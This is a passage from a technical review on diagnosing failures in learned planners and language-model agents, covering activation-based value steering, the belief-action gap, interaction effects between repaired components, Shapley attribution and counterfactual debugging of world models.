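A second method, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations change when values change. For Grid, the team collected pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one and a wall in the other. From the differences in activations, $\Delta h_i$, and in decoded values, $\Delta v_i$, they fitted a matrix

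$$B=\arg\min_B \sum_i w_i\lVert \Delta h_i-B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ weights the pairs and $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $B$ small. To change the values by $\delta v$, they add $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. In the two-number example above, this corresponds to moving along $(1,0)$ instead of $(1,-1)$. These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mostly in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did edits from a shuffled version of the method.

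Finally, the team let the probe choose an action at each step and used these edits to push the model towards it.

| Model | Grid success, before and after | WebShop reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen 32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Each Grid figure comes from 100 maps. The 7B model's gain is significant on a paired test regardless of how many individual maps steering gained and lost to produce it. GPT-OSS-20B's net gain of six maps would be significant only if steering lost no maps ($p=0.031$). With seven gained and one lost, $p$ is 0.07.

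The edits improved the agents' choices, but this doesn't prove that the models use value. Turning a free cell into a wall changes both the value of each move and what a model encodes about the map. Similarly, two products differ in more than their expected reward. The edits may work because they carry some of this other information.

### The belief-action gap

Luo's team had to decide in advance what a good action was. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead inferred the agent's values from its choices. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a 9×9 grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. Okcu's team analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs and compared the action the model gave after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately.

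Their probes read what they call the agent's beliefs about where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. In states held out from training, the key and door probes were always right before reasoning and right about 89% of the time after it. The position probe named the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. It came within one cell in 95.5% of cases before and 60.8% after.

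To infer values, the team fitted a function $g$ that makes the agent's observed actions as likely as possible under

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{g(s_a)},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. If the probes give a belief $q$, a probability for each possible state, the *belief-action gap* of the chosen action $a$ is

$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{q}\big[g(s_{a'})\big]-\mathbb E_{q}\big[g(s_a)\big].$$

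The gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. Averaged over all decisions, it fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

Some of that fall may come from the less precise probes. Suppose the agent goes right. In cell A, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 0, and in cell B the values are reversed. A probe that assigns all the probability to cell A gives a gap of 2. A probe that assigns each cell a probability of one half gives a gap of zero for the same move, because both actions are then worth 1 on average.

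The team's second measure, the expected gain from learning the exact state before acting, reflects this effect. It is 0 with the certain probe and 1 with the uncertain one. In the held-out states, the gap fell by 0.117 and this measure rose by 0.088, so their sum fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

The inferred values also describe the agent's goals only roughly. They predicted 45.2% of held-out actions after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. An action can therefore look inconsistent simply because $g$ describes the agent badly.

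Three decisions provide more direct evidence. In each, the agent moved towards a blocked cell, but when asked separately, the model correctly answered that the cell was blocked. These cases prove that such errors occur but don't show how common they are. The question may also have led the model to work out something it hadn't used when it chose the move.

The team then interrupted the model's reasoning, edited the activations of up to twelve of the latest tokens and asked for an action immediately.

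| Edit | Model takes the intended action |
|---|---|
| add a direction associated with that action | 3.6% |
| add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| copy a few dimensions from a decision with that action | 0% |
| copy the activations of all twelve tokens from such a decision | 20.8% |

Skipping one component of a layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, more than any of these edits did. Skipping a component isn't meant to produce a particular action, so the figure only measures how often the skip disrupts the planner's choice.

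Changing the text worked much better. The team added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. This made that move the first choice every time when the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues say the failed edits don't show that the information in the activations is unused. The model could still draw on all its earlier reasoning, so the edited tokens may have held only one of many copies of that information. Also, the probe at this point predicted how settled the model's choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, whereas the edits were meant to change which action the model chose. The experiment did not edit the decoded position, key or door, so the belief-action gap still lacks an intervention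 test.

### Ignored values and different values

When a probe is correct but the action is wrong, Luo and colleagues infer that the model computed a value and failed to use it. The model may instead be choosing actions by a different value. Their Grid target counts unseen cells as free. If the goal is four steps away through unseen cells and six steps away through cells known to be free, the target ranks the first route higher. A model that avoids unseen cells would take the second, which is a good choice by the value it uses.

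The loops also fit this explanation. An agent that prefers cells with a shorter straight-line distance to the goal has to step back when it meets a wall, and its next step returns it to the wall. The probe might still recover the correct path lengths, because the prompt contains everything needed to compute them.

The probe may have done part of the computation itself. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.977. They think the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, which nearly determines the reward. They found no sign that the network compares the values of different plans.

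As a control, Okcu's team fitted values to the same activations twice on a grid with four rooms, once using the best possible actions and once using the agent's own actions. The first fit predicted 96.0% of the best actions, while the second predicted only 45.4% of the agent's. This seems to support the view that the model doesn't use its values, but the best actions would be easier to predict in any case because they follow a fixed rule, while the agent's are partly random. A fairer comparison for the 45.4% would be how often the agent repeats its own choice when it faces the same state again.

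To tell the two explanations apart, an engineer can write down rival values, such as straight-line distance or a path length that penalises unseen cells, and fit them to some of the agent's choices. The engineer then checks how well each rival predicts the agent's other choices in states where the rival and the original target favour different actions. If a rival predicts these choices about as well as the agent's own repeated choices do, the agent is following a different value. If every rival fails, the agent is more likely to be ignoring its values, although an untested rival could still explain its behaviour.

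To show that the agent ignores the value, an engineer has to remove it. Luo's edits add information about value, so they test only whether it can influence a choice, not whether it normally does. An engineer could instead erase the value from every layer where a probe can read it, until newly trained probes fail, and erase the same number of random directions as a control. Probes must still be able to read the map afterwards, because losing the map would itself harm the agent's choices. If the agent's choices stay the same, it was ignoring the value. If it starts to fail in states it used to get right, it was using the value there, and its original mistakes came from something that outweighed the value.

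## Reaching a diagnosis when several parts are at fault

Most of the tests so far identify a single faulty part. If a planner has two, repairing only one may barely help because the other still spoils the plan. The engineer therefore has to find out how the faults combine as well as which ones are present.

### An order for the tests

Checking for simple mistakes comes before examining the trained parts, because a simple mistake can look like a bad model. Singh's wrongly scaled actions gave that impression. So did the planners that Vesessook and Yang repaired by scoring the state at which execution stops.

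The logs of failed runs come next, because checking them requires no extra experiments. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) compares LeWorldModel's predicted cost on Cube with its cost after acting. The predicted cost is the elites' average at the end of one search. The cost after acting is the elites' average in the first round of the next search, once the robot has moved and taken a new picture. In 35 of 52 failed episodes the cost rose more than fivefold, which suggests that the plan went worse than predicted. The ratio is rough, because the second average comes from a search that has only just begun. Computing the ratio for successful episodes too would show how large a jump is normal.

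Rerunning a planner with a different goal distance, more candidates, more replanning or a new sampling method needs only computing time. A new sampling method can also put a lower bound on the search's share of the failures. Yin and colleagues found such a method after noticing that released planners draw each action independently, although their predictors take actions in blocks of five. The average of five independent draws has only a fifth of the variance of a single draw, so the search rarely tries a long, steady movement. Yin's team instead drew one action per block and used it for all five steps. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same cost functions and number of candidates. The search was therefore responsible for at least 55% of the original failures (at least 38% at 95% confidence).

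VIScore needs only seconds per checkpoint and can suggest whether to first score a known solution, train probes or check the cost by distance, all of which take more preparation. Testing with correct dynamics belongs near the end, because the simulator has to run every candidate. You et al. needed 9,000 simulator runs per plan, so they tested 100 episodes with one planner seed instead of their usual 300 with three.

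The table lists common results, roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive.

| Result | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Success falls as the goal moves away | short rollout, or a cost that flattens | nearby intermediate goals |
| Success rises with more candidates or a new sampler | search | repeat the other tests with the better search |
| Cost jumps after execution | predictor | cost of real outcomes |
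| Success stays low with nearby goals | predictor, or one hard stretch | success by segment |
| Known solution costs less than every candidate | search, or a cost that misguides it | new sampler, cost by distance |
| A failing candidate costs no more than the known solution | predictor or cost | cost of real outcomes |
| Real outcomes rank well, predicted ones badly | predictor | correct dynamics |
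| Real outcomes rank badly too | cost or encoder | probe of the latent state |
| Probe reads the state, but the cost barely reflects it | cost | cost based on the probe |
| Neither correct dynamics nor a correct cost helps much | both, or a third part | both swaps together |

To diagnose a single puzzling failure, an engineer can start with the cost of real outcomes. *PhyLatent* (2026) does this for three failures on Cube by restoring the simulator to the moment of each decision.

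### A constructed case

Take an invented planner that has to push a block round a partition to a goal. It succeeds in 40 of 100 episodes.

In most of the 60 failures, the block ends up against the partition, on the wrong side. Quadrupling the number of candidates raises success only to 41. In 50 of the failures, some failing candidate has a lower cost than a known solution, so these are scoring failures, which could come from either the predictor or the cost. Further tests suggest that both are at fault. The cost stops rising about halfway across the room, and plans that involve a push usually turn out worse than predicted.

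The engineer now swaps each part for a correct one, keeping the search and the episodes the same. The simulator supplies the correct dynamics. The correct cost is the number of steps left on the shortest route. When the learned predictor stays in place, computing that number requires a probe to read the block's position from the predicted latent state. The probe can add its own errors, so the cost swap is a less reliable test than the dynamics swap.

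| | Learned cost | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 40% | 50% |
| Correct dynamics | 45% | 90% |

The single swaps gain 5 and 10 points. If these gains simply added up, 45 of the 60 failures would remain, and an engineer who stopped here would probably blame the search. But the two swaps together gain 50 points. The difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains is the interaction:

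$$(90-40)-(45-40)-(50-40)=90-45-50+40=35.$$

If only the dynamics model is correct, the predictions are right, but pushing the block straight at the partition still has the lowest cost. The planner aims for the gap when only the cost function is correct, but the block doesn't move as predicted.

If no swap breaks an episode that already worked, the interaction can also be expressed in episode counts. Let $b$ be the number of failures that need both repairs and $e$ the number that either repair fixes alone. Adding the two separate gains counts the $e$ episodes twice and leaves out the $b$ episodes, so the interaction is $b-e$. Here $e$ can't exceed 5, the number of failures that correct dynamics fix alone, so between 35 and 40 of the 60 failures need both repairs.

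The main cause is a cost function that doesn't guide the planner round the partition, combined with a predictor that gets pushes wrong. The ten failures that remain after both swaps must have another cause, such as the search or the step limit.

### Dividing the gain between the parts

People will still ask how much of the 50-point gain belongs to each part. The answer depends on the order of repair. If the engineer corrects the dynamics first, they bring 5 points and the cost brings the next 45. If the cost comes first, it brings 10 and the dynamics bring 40. Averaging over both orders gives

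$$\text{dynamics}=\frac{5+40}{2}=22.5,\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{10+45}{2}=27.5.$$

This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. With two parts, each part's share is its separate gain plus half the interaction. The shares add up to the total gain and don't depend on the order in which the parts are taken.

But the shares don't describe anything inside the planner. At least 35 episodes fail unless both parts are right, and it makes no sense to say that the predictor caused 45% of each failure. The shares also depend on how the engineer divides up the system. Suppose the engineer splits the correct cost into a state reading and a distance formula, and neither helps without the other. Averaging over all six orders of the three parts now gives each part 16.7 points. The predictor's share has fallen from 22.5 to 16.7, although the planner and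 all its success rates are the same.

The shares also don't predict how much a repair will help. A team that can make only one repair should expect to gain 5 points from fixing the dynamics or 10 from fixing the cost, rather than their shares of 22.5 and 27.5.

### Interactions in real planners

You et al. tested all four combinations of predictor and cost on LeWorldModel, using either the original predictor or the simulator, and either latent distance or their shortest-path cost. The shortest-path cost is better than latent distance but not perfect. The table shows success rates in percent and includes two other pairs of changes.

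| Planner and task | Neither change | First change only | Second change only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You, Cube, 100 steps: dynamics, cost | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 | +17 |
| You, TwoRoom, 75 steps: dynamics, cost | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 | +11 |
| Yin, three tasks: predictor, sampler | 93.8 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Zhao, TwoRoom, 100 steps: lower-level training, upper-level training | 48 | 79 | 76 | 92 | −15 |

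On Cube, using correct dynamics added 7 points with the old cost and 24 with the new one. That 17-point difference could be chance, since there were only 100 episodes, but You's team found a positive difference in all nine combinations of task and distance they ran, ranging from 3 to 17 points. In this model, better predictions seem to help more when the cost is also better.

In TwoRoom, using correct dynamics alone lowered success, as it had in the *IMWM* test. When You's team also changed the cost, the same kind of search reached every goal at all three distances, so the search could succeed when it was not guided by misleading latent distances.

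In Yin's comparison, the effect of changing the sampler did not depend on the predictor. DINO-WM and DDP-WM share an encoder but have different predictors. The new sampler reduced each model's failures by 18 in 450 episodes, so the gap between the models stayed at eight failures. In a case like this, an engineer can test and repair the parts separately.

In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained one or both levels of a two-level planner on their own multi-step predictions instead of on single steps. Either change alone raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and both together raised it by 44. Success can't exceed 100%, so a second repair has less room to help, and its smaller gain may not mean that the two changes fix the same failures. Training the lower level this way multiplied the odds of success (successes per failure) by 4.1 on its own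 and by 3.6 when the upper level already had the new training, so the two changes barely interact on that scale. In the constructed case, the repairs still interact when measured in odds, because correct dynamics multiply the odds by 1.2 with the learned cost and by 9 with the correct one.

### Finding the prediction errors that matter

If the predictor is at fault, the engineer still has to find out which of its errors to fix. An early way to look for them is to check predictions against the rules of the task. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, proposed such a checklist for planners that search with learned models. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops, and the troops attack the other player's bases. It looks two moves ahead with a learned predictor and a learned estimate of the chance of winning. The checklist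 has three kinds of rule:

- State rules exclude impossible situations, such as troops on the field when no building could have produced them.
- Transition rules exclude impossible changes. A damaged base, for example, never regains health.
- Symmetry rules compare two predictions. Swapping the top and bottom lanes of the map should swap them in the predicted outcome as well.

In one game the agent lost, the health of a single enemy base rose in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions. Seven graduate students who had never seen the agent then wrote 126 rules of their own. Ninety-eight followed from the rules of the game, 12 described what usually happens, and 16 rested on mistaken assumptions.

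The agent still won 80–90% of its games against other agents, so many of these errors may be harmless. The method also requires states that people can read, so Lam and colleagues exclude planners with latent states. A probe on predicted latent states could partly solve this problem by letting a rule flag a block that moves before anything touches it. The control would be the same probe applied to latent states encoded from real pictures.

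The size of an error is an unreliable guide too. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ran 300 candidates from each starting state and split the squared prediction error into two parts. If $p_j$ is the predicted latent state for candidate $j$, $z_j$ the real one, and $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ their averages over $K$ candidates, then

$$\frac1K\sum_j\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_j\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2 .$$

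The first part is an error that all candidates share, and the second is an error in the differences between them. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the error in the differences gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared error.

The shared part can also matter, because a shared error in latent states doesn't add the same amount to every cost. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two candidates actually end at 1 and 3. A shared error of −3 moves the predictions to −2 and 0, so the worse candidate appears to reach the goal exactly. In a separate test on LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on PushT and Reacher. An engineer therefore has to try both corrections on the planner's own candidates.

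Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, test which errors cause a drop in score. They take a policy that does well in a world model and a recorded real run in which it did worse. They replay the run, using the world model instead of the real environment to determine what happens next at chosen steps. If the score recovers, the mismatch between the world model and the environment at those steps caused some of the drop. They give each time step a Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score across different combinations of steps.

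A run of 1,000 steps has $2^{1000}$ combinations, so the method begins with large blocks. It splits the run in half, measures the effect of each half, drops any block that has no effect and splits the rest again.

Li, Lee and colleagues tested the method on games with planted faults. They used an unchanged simulator as the world model and a disturbed copy of it as the real world.

- In Pong, the screen went black at random moments, and the agent's score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, were responsible. The first cost the agent nothing visible until about step 600.
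- In CoinRun, a platform game, either a coin brought a penalty instead of a reward or a gust of wind cut jumps short. Undoing the faults that the method ranked highest restored the full score in every test.
- In a small grid world, the disturbed copy subtracted a penalty at one, two or five steps. The method found all of them, even in runs of a million steps.

The method needed 156 simulated runs for 3,000 steps of Pong, while the same calculation without blocks failed even with 5,000 runs. The perfect results on Pong are partly due to how the team chose the number of blackouts to undo, which was the smallest number that restored the score under the method's own ranking. The grid world is a fairer test because the team knew the answer in advance, but it is also very easy.

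None of these experiments used a trained world model. With a latent predictor, the engineer would have to turn a predicted latent state back into a full simulator state before the run could continue. The method assumes that only a few errors matter and that they all do harm. If a helpful error and a harmful one fall in the same block, their effects can cancel, and the method may drop both.

### Confirming the diagnosis with a predicted repair

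An explanation based on 60 failures will fit those 60 failures, so a better test is to write down a prediction and then try repairs on new episodes. The prediction should state which repair will work, roughly how much it will help, and which repair will not work. Jia and colleagues did this when they predicted how a larger search would behave on PushT and Meta-World. Another option is to cause the suspected fault on purpose, as they did by rounding the predictor's weights.

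Writing down predictions before collecting data is useful because some of them turn out to be wrong. Min and colleagues wrote down four predictions before collecting 2,048 new PushT starts to compare two groups of training methods. The groups differed as predicted in their errors twenty model steps ahead, but the prediction for five steps was wrong. It remained unclear whether either group led to better choices of action.

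A change has to be judged by its effect on planning success. On Reacher, one of Min's training methods reduced the error in the differences between candidates by 8.4%, but planning success changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5).

It also matters which failures a repair removes. The new predictor in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* solved 43 of the 52 Cube episodes that LeWorldModel had failed, and still solved every episode that LeWorldModel had solved. Most of the reduction was in failures with a large jump in cost, as one would expect if prediction errors had caused them. But two thirds of all the failures had such a jump, so a repair that fixed failures at random would also have removed mostly these.

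In the constructed case, the engineer plans two repairs: a cost trained on step counts and a predictor retrained on more pushes. Trained parts will be worse than correct ones, so the prediction leaves some room. Each repair alone should gain less than 15 points, both together should gain at least 30, and a larger search should gain less than 5. On 200 new episodes, the original planner succeeds in 41%, the new predictor brings 46%, the new cost 52% and both together 78%. The larger search reaches 42%. The joint gain is 37 points, and the interaction is

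$$78-46-52+41=21,$$

which supports the diagnosis. If the new cost alone had brought 75%, the planner would have improved almost as much, but the diagnosis would have been wrong, because most of the failures would not have needed a better predictor.
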